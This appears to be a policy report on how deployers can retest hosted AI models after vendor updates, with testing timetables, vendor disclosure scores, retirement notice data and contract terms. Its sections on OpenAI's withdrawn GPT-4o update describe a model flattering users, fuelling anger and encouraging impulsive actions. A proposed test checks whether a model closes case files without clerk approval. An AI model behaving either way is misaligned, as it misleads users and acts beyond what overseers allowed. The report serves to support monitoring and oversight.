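In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models whether and how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. Every model favoured founders from elite universities, but the overall pattern of effects by gender, origin and university changed in all four comparisons of an older model with its successor.

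The change was clearest at DeepSeek. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,400 more than the others it funded. With the new model, the gap in funding decisions grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts shrank to about €9,400. A fund that monitored only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had fallen by more than two thirds. Facchini tested the two DeepSeek models a year apart, so changes in how the host ran them may have contributed.

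Detecting a small bias requires a large test. With 1,000 pairs instead of 24,024, an employer's margin of error would be at least 0.9 points either way, too wide to detect GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.61 points. Such tests are easy to enlarge because nobody has to label the cases. The right result is that both applicants in a pair get the same answer.

### What takes hours and what takes weeks

One of Facchini's runs, with 5,400 requests, took 66 minutes. At that rate, the benefits office could run its 2,000 old claims through both versions three times in about two and a half hours, though scans may take longer than text. Wang and colleagues, who submitted 1,200 questions to each new model through its chat website, needed about a week per model. A deployer that wants quick results should therefore have its test set and scoring program ready before an update arrives.

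| Check | What it requires | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | A program that checks each answer | Under an hour |
| Old claims, three runs of each version | Claims with known queues | Three hours |
| Pairs that differ only in the claimant's name | Invented claims, no labels | A few hours |
| Review of apparent regressions | A clerk who knows the current rules | Half a day |
| Recent claims | 950 to 1,900 new labels | 10 to 19 working days |
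| Effects on staff and later steps | Trial use with real work | Several weeks |

The quick checks give stronger grounds for rejecting an update than for approving it. If the new version misses 28 of 200 old urgent claims and a clerk confirms the errors, the office has good reason to stop using it for urgent claims the same day. If it passes, the office still doesn't know how the new version handles this year's forms or whether clerks will notice its new mistakes. A pass would support restricted use at most, with staff handling the highest-stakes claims while the slower checks continue.

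If the office could predict which claims an update will break, it could save time by testing only those. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of such failures in six pairs of open models on six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the best sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while changes in the probabilities it gave to possible answers helped more with harder maths and code. No sign worked best everywhere, and most require access to the model's internals that hosted services don't provide. Sheng and Lu also suggest sending risky cases back to the old model, which a deployer can do only until that model is retired.

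*From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, a framework for AI-generated dietary advice, allows a partial retest only when a change is isolated and cannot affect the clinical decision. By that standard, the office could run a partial retest after changing how its software displays a queue, but a new model would require it to repeat every check the model could affect.

### Why vendors' scores are not enough

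A vendor's published scores can help a deployer decide what to test first, but they measure performance on tasks the vendor chose, with the vendor's prompts. Wang and colleagues cite a reduction of about 38% in hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) for ChatGPT-5.2. On their exam, ChatGPT-4o gave 77 wrong answers and ChatGPT-5.2 gave 64, a drop of 17% that could be chance. Both figures may well be right, since they measure different things, but a hospital needs the one closest to its own work.

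General scores are least informative about how a model handles local rules and habits. On Epstein's Australian questions, the 28 models scored from 51.5% to 92.7%, and 86% of the failures disappeared when the prompt included the text of the rule. Improving the prompt might therefore help a deployer more than switching to a better model. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later releases generally scored higher but varied widely, and that results on the harder tasks depended on each hospital's terminology. It recommends that hospitals consider keeping a fixed version and re-evaluating before they upgrade.

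The vendor knows some things that a deployer can't easily measure, such as how the model behaves over millions of requests and which tools it has gained. The deployer should look for these in the vendor's capability disclosure and use its own tests for the rest.

### Testing abilities the old version did not have

Passing the test on old claims is weak evidence about any new abilities, because the test records only which queue the model chose. A model that chose the right queue and also closed the file would still pass.

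To test an ability such as closing files, the office needs new cases and a safe place to run them, like a copy of the case system with invented claimants. It should give the model the tools it would have in live use, include letters that invite it to act, and record every action it attempts. There is no old error rate to compare with, so the office must set an absolute limit. For example, it could require the model to process 300 such letters without closing any file before a clerk approves the closure. As with the format errors, passing would rule out only a failure rate above about 1%, and only on letters like those in the test.

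## What observation of hosted models shows about notice and change

A maximum interval for reassessment helps only if the deployer learns of an update soon after it happens. Vendors are fairly reliable about announcing new models and giving notice before they retire old ones, but less so about disclosing when a model's behaviour changes while its name stays the same.

### What vendors publish about their changes

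In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine vendors on 29 questions about whether an outsider can tell which version is running, what has changed and when a version will be withdrawn. The vendors were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

| Practice | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 of 9 |
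| Keeps public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Documents a version that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which version each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served model is the one it evaluated | 0 of 9 |

The release notes mostly cover launches and prices. Only three or four of the nine vendors describe changes in how a model already in use behaves (the figure is four in the paper's text but three in the score beside it). An office could therefore read every release note from a typical vendor and still miss a change that affects its claims.

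Seven vendors don't publish which version an alias points to. The office can partly work around this by recording the model name returned with each answer, which is sometimes a dated version. Nobody outside the vendor can check that name, but if it changes, the alias almost certainly points to a different version. Hosting services also redirect names. Groq, for example, automatically sends requests for older Llama models to newer ones.

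The zero in the last row limits how far a deployer can rely on a capability disclosure. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't explain how the names correspond. Anthropic comes closest to linking the tested model to the one customers use. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company evaluated the final released version, although some dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions.

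Staff who use a vendor's chatbot have less information about the model version than developers whose software requests a model by name. Of the seven vendors that run both a chatbot and a service for developers, none discloses which dated version the chatbot uses, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its notes for developers. The assistant that summarises letters at the benefits office could change, and the office would have no version number to record.

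Hosting services rarely disclose the numerical precision at which they run a model. Of the seven that Abraham and Bucknall looked at, only Together AI does. Microsoft's Azure adds a default content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Such a filter might block letters that mention suicide, which are among those the office most needs to read.

The extra time that another host offers varies. An older Cohere model lasted 338 days longer on Amazon's cloud than on Cohere's own service, compared with 143 days for Claude 3 Haiku. Either extension would cover a 90-day reassessment, but hosts set their own dates, so a deployer shouldn't plan on having extra time.

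One person assigned the scores, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each one but did not score the vendors independently. The scores also rest on public documents and ordinary customer access, so a vendor that warns its large customers privately gets no credit. A gap of a point or two between vendors therefore means little. The zeros are more reliable, because the researchers searched for a counterexample whenever they found no vendor that met a criterion.

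### Which changes should require disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace the legal idea of a "material" or "substantial" change with three triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the vendor would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark results shift beyond a threshold, refusals change significantly, or a dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift beyond a threshold, or the model keeps to a required format less often | Update its documentation |
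| Component | The vendor changes the system prompt, a safety filter, routing, retrieval, tools or the computing budget for each answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

For a deployer with a pinned version, the component trigger would probably help most. It covers the changes that pinning doesn't prevent, and nobody has to decide first whether a change is large enough to matter. If the office saw on Tuesday that the vendor had replaced a safety filter, and on Wednesday the model marked half as many claims urgent, it would know to check the new filter first.

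The drawback is that a vendor may adjust such parts often, and most adjustments will make no difference to a benefits claim. After each log entry, the office could check the output format and rerun its old claims, which takes a few hours, and do the full reassessment only if the results change.

The researchers acknowledge that a vendor that knows the drift trigger's fixed prompts can keep the model's answers to them steady while its other behaviour changes. They suggest rotating the prompts or giving trusted outsiders a secret set. They leave open which kinds of behaviour the prompts should cover.

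### How much notice comes before retirement

In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It used to promise more. An older copy of the page, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, with entries up to September 2024, gave six months for all but its first generation of models. The notices since then have become much shorter:

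| Claude model | Notice | Retirement | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 and Sonnet 3 | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 181 |
| Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| Sonnet 3.5 | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 76 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
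| Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |

A deployer that planned around six months' notice in 2024 now has a third of that, about 60 days. If it starts reassessing on the day of the notice and takes 45 days (California's limit), it has 15 days left to switch models. If it takes 90 days (the period in Colorado's replaced act), it finishes a month after the old model becomes unavailable.

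A deployer doesn't have to wait for the notice to start testing a replacement. Anthropic lists an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, which appears to be exactly one year after launch. If so, Opus 5.5, the recommended replacement for Opus 4.5, came out on 22 September 2026. A deployer that began testing it that day would have 122 days before Opus 4.5 is retired, twice the notice period. Users of Sonnet 4.5 had less extra time, because its replacement seems to have come out only two days before the notice.

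Deployers can also use a model's earliest retirement date for planning. Anthropic has guaranteed Opus 5.5 until at least September 2027, but the earliest retirement date for Haiku 4.5 passed in October 2026. A deployer using Haiku 4.5 could receive 60 days' notice of its retirement at any time and should already be testing a successor.

Some deployers won't get a message when a model is being retired. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own API, the interface for customers' software. It tells those who use its models through a cloud platform to check which dates apply to them instead of relying on an email. At an office that bought its sorter from a contractor, probably nobody checks those dates unless it is someone's job.

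OpenAI gave 183 days' notice for GPT-5 but changed its recommended replacement during that period. A discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, quotes GPT-5.5 as the replacement, but OpenAI later recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. The office in the earlier timetable therefore had a recommended model to test over the summer, but by the autumn OpenAI was recommending a different one.

OpenAI also changed its recommended replacement for an image model. In June, its *Deprecations* page recommended that users of gpt-image-1-mini move to gpt-image-2 by 1 December. The page later recommended two newer models instead, which OpenAI's changelog shows it released on 4 November, 27 days before the shutdown. A deployer that had already tested gpt-image-2 could reasonably have stayed with it. When recommendations change like this, test cases that work on any model remain more useful than an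 early choice of replacement.

The forum discussion also shows that aliases can confuse people. A developer who had pinned a dated version of GPT-5 mini asked whether switching to the general name, gpt-5-mini, would be a safe way to migrate. Another user replied that the general name points to the dated version. Switching would therefore have changed the name in the developer's software but not the model.

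Other changes come with much less notice. According to the web guide *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, OpenAI gives at least three months' notice for chat variants but as little as two weeks for preview models, and may shorten either period for safety or legal reasons. Some models on Azure have only a retirement date, without the usual earlier stage in which Microsoft closes a model to new customers, according to a copy of Microsoft's page on *model retirements*.

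| Event | Notice | Time for a 45-day reassessment | Time for a 90-day reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI retires GPT-5 | 183 days | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI retires a chat variant | At least 3 months | Yes | Barely |
| Anthropic retires a released model | At least 60 days | Yes | No |
| Microsoft makes a new version the default | At least 2 weeks | No | No |
| OpenAI retires a preview model | As little as 2 weeks | No | No |

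Deployers should keep preview models out of any work that needs a reassessment, since the 10 working days of labelling in the benefits office's plan would alone take up the whole two weeks.

### How fast new versions arrive

Judging again by Anthropic's retirement dates, the company released five Opus models between February and September 2026. The last two columns show how long a deployer would have used an assessed version if it had switched to each one on release day and taken all the time allowed:

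| Model | Apparent release in 2026 | Days until the next | Days assessed, 45-day limit | Days assessed, 90-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 70 | 25 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 57 | 12 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 60 | 15 | 0 |

The deployer would have run an assessed model on 52 of 229 days under the 45-day limit, and on none under the 90-day limit. DeepSeek's alias switched to a new release at a similar pace, about once every two months. Gaps between releases can be far shorter. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol.

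A deployer with a pinned version can skip most of these releases. Claude Opus 4.1, whose name includes the date 5 August 2025, was available until 5 August 2026. A deployer could have used it until then, skipped Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, and moved straight to Opus 4.8, the recommended replacement. This would have required one reassessment instead of four. However, the change between models is larger, and the deployer has to work with the old model's faults until the switch.

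A 45-day or 90-day limit is therefore workable for a deployer that chooses its updates but close to useless for one that takes each update automatically.

### Finding changes that nobody announced

In the best-known study of changes in a hosted model, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of generated code that ran directly had fallen from 52% to 10%. This figure measures only whether the code ran without editing, so it does not prove the conclusion many readers drew, that the model had become worse at programming.

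The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. The test ran each answer exactly as it came, so the marks alone could make an answer fail, and they explain much of the drop. A person copying the code would hardly have noticed the marks, but they would have broken a company's software if it ran the answers automatically.

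To detect a change, a deployer can send the same requests at intervals and compare the answers. Because answers vary from run to run, the comparison has to be statistical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) collected about ten answers to each prompt from a hosted model and from a reference copy, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same model. The test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. They also applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 differed detectably from those produced with Meta's published weights.

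Repeated sampling gets expensive if a deployer does it every hour. Chauvin and colleagues found a cheaper method for services that report log probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) was under the model. Their test requests a single token and tracks these numbers over time. It could detect one additional step of training at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

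Many services don't report log probabilities, so in 2026 the same group looked for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two words. On these prompts, a tiny change in the model can change which word is more likely. The method cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only the model's text, but it is harder to apply to models that reason at length before answering.

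A vendor that wanted to hide a change could defeat some of these tests. Cai and colleagues (2025) found that methods based on text alone have trouble detecting a compressed copy of a model, or a service that sends only some requests to a substitute. Most deployers are more likely to face a careless vendor than a deceptive one, so the benefits office has less reason to worry about this than a regulator does.

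Very sensitive tests have the opposite problem for a deployer, because they react to changes that make no difference to its work. The office would do better with a cruder test based on its own claims. Suppose it runs the same 200 old claims every night and counts the answers that differ from the usual ones. If nothing has changed, about 2% differ through ordinary variation, or 4 a night. The office investigates if it finds 10 or more:

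- Chance alone sets off the alarm about once in 135 nights.
- An update that changes the answers to 5% of the claims adds 10 differences, enough to set it off on the first night.
- An update that changes 1% of the answers takes about three weeks to detect.

Five per cent is realistic, because 100 of the 2,000 answers in the earlier comparison of two versions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At the speed Facchini recorded, 200 requests take two or three minutes.

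The claims in this test never change, so a new form or a different mix of claimants can't cause an alarm. The office's own software could, so the office should also log its changes to the prompt. The office can then compare the new answers with the known queues to see whether the answers are better or worse.

Deployers used to get steadier answers by setting the model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary, to zero. Anthropic now rejects any temperature other than the default on Claude 4.7 and later models, and has removed the setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. A nightly test on these models has to allow for more variation, for example by running each claim several times. Software that still sends the setting may get an error, so an office should check for this before moving from an older Claude model.

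A deployer should also check its contract before publishing results. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine vendors have terms that restrict benchmarking, either directly or through clauses about competing products. A benefits office that tests its own system is unlikely to count as a competitor, but its position might be less clear if it shares the results with other offices. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith benchmarking for audits, oversight or academic research.

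### What a contract can add

Vendors' public policies give every customer the same notice, and a contract can give a particular customer more. The most detailed attempt comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government. The draft it released in March 2026, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained several terms that bear on reassessment:

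- Before discontinuing or replacing a model, the contractor makes a reasonable effort to let the agency use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- The contractor reports any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output less truthful, within seven days of identifying it.
- The agency may run its own automated tests on the live system at any time, and the contractor provides the tools to do so.
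- The agency may suspend use until the contractor has dealt with performance problems.

*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the June 2026 revision, which added a duty to give 30 days' written notice before any planned material change, including replacing or materially changing a model. The revision also required immediate notice of emergency changes, followed by an account of how the contractor could repair or reverse them. That account would be particularly useful to a deployer, which could return to the earlier version if the vendor reversed the change.

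Contractors objected to promising what they didn't control, since many of them build on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or another vendor whose terms they can't negotiate. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) argued that such a contractor often won't know about a change unless the vendor publishes release notes. It asked GSA to require notice only of changes that the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, wanted GSA to phase in the requirements.

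The objection is partly fair. A contractor can't pass on a warning it never received, and the scorecard suggests that vendors often don't give one. But the contractor can still run a nightly test like the one above, and it is often in a better position to do this than the agency because one test can serve many customers. If the agency asked only for what the contractor already knows, the contractor would have no reason to test for changes.

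GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets the agency use it before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. It keeps the seven-day notice. Its suspension provision drops the earlier wording about performance problems and lets the government suspend use at any time. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

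The final terms also keep the side-by-side period, with an exception that addresses the contractors' main complaint. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that when a third party retires the model, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Neither Will nor Zava lists the June draft's 30-day notice of planned changes among the final terms.

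The final terms fit the benefits office's testing plan fairly well. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, and labelling claims for both versions takes 19, which leaves little time to review the results. The 15 days for a minor version contain about 11 working days. That is enough only if the old version's results are already on file, in which case the labelling takes 10.

The exception for third parties slightly shortens the customer's notice. On 30 September, Anthropic announced that it would retire Sonnet 4.5 in 61 days. A contractor that used the full five business days would have told its customer on 7 October, leaving 54 days.

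The seven-day notice is less protective, because the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the problem. Suppose the contractor notices a fault on the day it appears and takes the whole week to report it. In the office's worst case of 6 extra harmful errors a day, there would be 30 over five working days, which is half the office's allowance. If the contractor also takes a week to notice the fault, the office will have used up its allowance by the time it is told. The notice can therefore supplement the office's own monitoring but not replace it.

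The clause has been in effect for less than two months, so it is too early to know whether contractors will meet these deadlines. Zava recommends that private deployers borrow the clause's structure, though few have the US government's bargaining power. A deployer can ask when the evaluation period starts, which model name it can use for testing while the old version still runs, and whether it can test the live system as well as a demonstration copy. If it buys through a contractor, it can also ask to see the vendor's original notice.

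The deployer also needs somewhere to run its test cases during the evaluation period. OpenAI scheduled Evals, the service its customers use to test models, to shut down on 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5. A deployer that used Evals to compare Sonnet 4.5 with its replacement would have had to rebuild its tests during the same 61 days.

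## What deployers have done: surveys, procedures and incidents

Surveys of hospitals and financial firms provide fairly good evidence on whether deployers test the AI they buy. There is less evidence on how soon they retest it after an update, and it has to be gathered from published procedures and from incidents described mostly by the vendors themselves.

### What hospitals and banks report

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers from 2,253 US hospitals to a yearly, federally funded survey on their information technology. The hospitals answered between April and September 2024, and the response rate was 51%. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, such as software that scores a patient's risk of sepsis, 80% got at least some of it from the company that supplied their electronic records.

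The survey asked what share of these models the hospital had evaluated using its own data:

| Type of evaluation | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Only about 3% to 5% of hospitals remain, so very few said they had evaluated none of their models. It is more worrying that nearly a fifth of respondents, who were typically chief information officers, didn't know whether anyone checked the models after the hospital introduced them. A hospital in that position is unlikely to have a deadline for retesting a model.

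The survey has no question about when hospitals evaluate a model after an update. The wording for the last row was "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that checked its sepsis score once, a month after launch, could answer "all models", as could a hospital that repeats the check after every new release. The share of hospitals that retest most of their models after each update is therefore at most 58%, and could be much lower.

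The benefits office probably has most in common with hospitals owned by state or local governments. Of these, 48% monitored all or most of their models, compared with 81% of for-profit hospitals. The share was 38% among independent hospitals and 62% among hospitals in a larger group, perhaps because a group can test a model once for all its members, though their patients may differ. Small public offices that use the same vendor could share testing in the same way.

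Chang and colleagues surveyed hospitals and found that 74% held more than one person or body accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Sharing responsibility may improve a review, but it could slow a weekend decision to switch a model off. They didn't ask who can make that decision.

This year's American Hospital Association (2026) questionnaire asks separately about generative AI, including the accuracy and bias of generated text and any monitoring after introduction. It also asks how many tools the hospital has information about, covering their development, testing and intended use, which should show how often vendors' disclosures reach the people who need them. It still doesn't ask about timing. One more question would be enough: how many days after the vendor last changed this tool did the hospital test it again on its own data?

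British financial firms seem to rely heavily on their vendors. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the figure reached 86% in the next survey, published on 26 October 2026.

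凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on the Financial Times, gives more of the 2026 results. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances of safety. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they described their own practice, so a difference of a few points means little, but 81% is a large majority even with these limits.

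The news report gives no figure for how soon firms retest after an update. A firm that relies mainly on assurances presumably does little testing of its own, and an assurance given before an update may not cover the updated model. Under the British rules described earlier, such an assurance would also be a poor reason for a bank to treat the changed model as validated.

Firms have been more careful about what they let AI do. Although 80% had deployed AI agents, only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself. This is the "no independent action" restriction, applied as a standing rule. A bank with such a rule has less to decide on the day of an update, because a worse model can make worse suggestions but can't act on them.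 The safeguard depends on traders noticing that the suggestions have got worse, and the caseworker experiment described earlier suggests that people often miss such changes.

In the same survey, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. A firm that plans to fall back on a second model should therefore check that the same company doesn't host both.

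### GitLab's procedure

GitLab sells companies a platform for writing and managing software. Some of the platform's features run on other companies' models, so GitLab is a deployer with customers of its own. GitLab's *AI Continuity Plan* describes what staff do when one of those vendors changes its terms, for example to allow itself to train models on customers' data.

GitLab's legal department reviews the new terms. If the terms would materially harm customers, GitLab considers temporarily disabling the affected feature and announces any loss of function on its status page. Meanwhile, engineers look for another model among those already connected to GitLab's systems. The team responsible for the feature and a separate validation group run a small-scale test of the candidate on the actual task, and if it passes, they redirect requests to it immediately.

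GitLab can change models quickly because its features send requests through an intermediate layer of software instead of calling a vendor's model directly. A single change there covers every feature that uses the model, and engineers usually don't have to wait for GitLab's monthly release to make it.

How long customers wait, and what they learn, depends on where the replacement comes from:

| Change | Check before use | Notice to customers |
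|---|---|---|
| Another model from an existing vendor | Small-scale test, if the change follows new terms | None, but GitLab updates its documentation |
| A model from a new vendor | Validation, privacy, security and contract reviews, and a readiness review | 30 days |

If none of the connected models is suitable, GitLab has to select a new vendor, complete the reviews and then wait out the 30-day customer objection period. A disabled feature could therefore stay off for well over a month. A deployer that wants a fallback within days needs to have finished the purchasing and legal work before anything goes wrong.

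The main weakness of GitLab's plan as a model for reassessment is that its procedure for changed terms would not start if a vendor kept its terms but released a version that missed twice as many urgent claims. GitLab might still notice the problem, because it monitors all its models through the same intermediate layer. The plan also sets no deadline for deciding whether to disable a feature or for testing a replacement, and it assigns the work to departments without naming the person who decides. The US memorandum M-25-21 also leaves the number of days open, but it requires a named official to accept the risk of a high-impact system.

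GitLab often turns on a new feature for a small percentage of users and watches the results before extending it, and this part of the plan is well worth copying. The benefits office could send 20 of its 400 daily claims to an updated model and have clerks check all 20. In the office's worst credible case, the update would add an average of 0.3 harmful errors a day, compared with 6 if the office sent it all 400.

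The policy in the first row of the table also affects GitLab's customers. If a benefits office bought its sorter from a contractor with the same policy, the contractor could replace the model with another from the same vendor and mention it only in the documentation. To learn of the change, the office would have to check the documentation regularly or ask for a contract clause requiring notice.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025

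OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail an update that went wrong. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, and it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a deployer's terms, OpenAI continued use for three days, applied a partial fix, and then fell back to an older version.

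Organisations whose staff used ChatGPT had much less information. OpenAI expected the changes to be subtle, so it didn't announce them proactively, and it included too little about them in its release notes. A company whose staff worked only on weekdays would have had the worst version on Thursday and Friday, before anyone had explained the problem.

The benefits office's usual test would probably have missed the sycophancy too, because the 2,000 old claims it uses contain letters from claimants but no opinions from clerks for the model to agree with. To test for sycophancy in an assistant that summarises letters, the office could ask about each letter twice, suggesting once that the letter is urgent and once that it isn't. If the answer changes to match the suggestion, the office has found a fault without needing to know the correct answer. Running a hundred letters would take a few minutes,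 so the office could repeat the test every week.

Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its automated tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, so the good results were not evidence against the fault that the testers had partly noticed.

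A deployer can easily make the same mistake, because a table of scores looks more objective than a clerk's remark that the summaries have become oddly cheerful. Two or three such remarks could reasonably trigger a short restriction while someone investigates. On the earlier figures, three days of restriction cost the benefits office $3,600 in staff time, about as much as two harmful errors.

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A deployer's changes can interact with a vendor's in the same way, so an office that rewrites its prompt while its vendor updates the model should test the new prompt and the new model together, even if each has passed with the old version of the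 other.

OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models, to explain their known limitations, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. The announcements should make changes easier for deployers to notice, but in August 2026 ChatGPT still didn't disclose which dated version it was using.

### Faults behind an unchanged model name

The GPT-4o problem came from a new version of the model. In August and September 2025, Anthropic's customers had problems with Claude Sonnet 4 even though its name and interface hadn't changed. Chishti and colleagues, citing Anthropic's post-mortem, attribute these problems to three bugs. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another fault inserted stray characters into the output.

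Pinning the model would not have protected deployers, because the faults were in the service around it. The kind of fault mostly determines whether a deployer would have noticed it. The benefits office's format check would catch stray characters in a queue name, and a clerk would see them in a summary.

A routing error that makes some answers slightly worse is much harder to find. Suppose it affects 32 of the 200 old claims (16%) that the office reruns each night. If the error changes half of those answers, the office will see 16 more differences than usual and will almost certainly get an alarm on the first night. If it changes one in twenty, the office will see fewer than two more, which would usually take over three weeks to trigger the alarm, and the vendor may have fixed the error by then.

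Chishti and colleagues may have encountered a smaller change of this kind during their own trial. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next, while Sonnet 4.5's output stayed stable. They suspect a silent change in the infrastructure, but the difference could also have been chance. Running the prompt twenty times on each day would have helped distinguish the two.

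Intermittent faults also make it harder to choose an interim option. If a fault affects only some requests, and the office can't tell which, restricting use to low-risk claims limits the damage but doesn't avoid the fault. Switching to another host might avoid it, if that host runs the model on its own servers and the office has already tested the model there.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

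In June 2026, deployers lost access to two models altogether. The US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time at which the order arrived, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the other dates:

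| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners |
| Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives the order, and disables both models for all customers |
| Friday 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
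| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services |

Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* also reports that the controls were lifted and that Anthropic planned to restore access from 1 July. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised only to restore access there as quickly as possible.

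Anthropic disputed the government's grounds and described the order as a misunderstanding, but this did not change deployers' options on Friday evening. They had received no notice, and nobody could say when the models would be back. Vendors' promises of 60 days' or six months' notice cover retirements that the vendors plan, not government orders.

The damage was probably small. In *Total Recall*, a commentary written during the suspension, the research firm Forrester considered substantial harm to companies unlikely because most had not yet built Fable 5 into their products. This is an analyst's opinion, not a count of affected companies, but it makes sense because the model had been out for only three days. Anthropic's older models also kept working, so customers who hadn't removed their previous setup could go back to it.

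A slow assessment would have protected the benefits office. The office needs 10 working days to label enough recent claims, and Fable 5 was available for only four. If the office had waited for the results before switching, its claims would still have been going to the old model when the order came, and it would have lost only some testing work.

If the office had already relied on the model, the 12-weekday suspension would have left 1,800 claims waiting by 1 July, about 180 of them urgent, because 400 claims arrive each day and clerks can sort only 250. The office could avoid most of this backlog by switching to another model, but it would know no more about the replacement than about any untested update. If it began labelling on Monday 15 June, it would have the first 330 results on the 18th and all 950 on the 26th. Had it tested the replacement in the spring, it could have switched on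 the Friday evening.

Forrester advises companies to test fallback models before they need them and to list every process that depends on a specific model name. It also suggests asking software suppliers which models their products contain and how they will announce changes. Otherwise, a benefits office could learn only after a model is suspended that its contractor's sorter, its letter summariser and its phone transcripts all depended on it.

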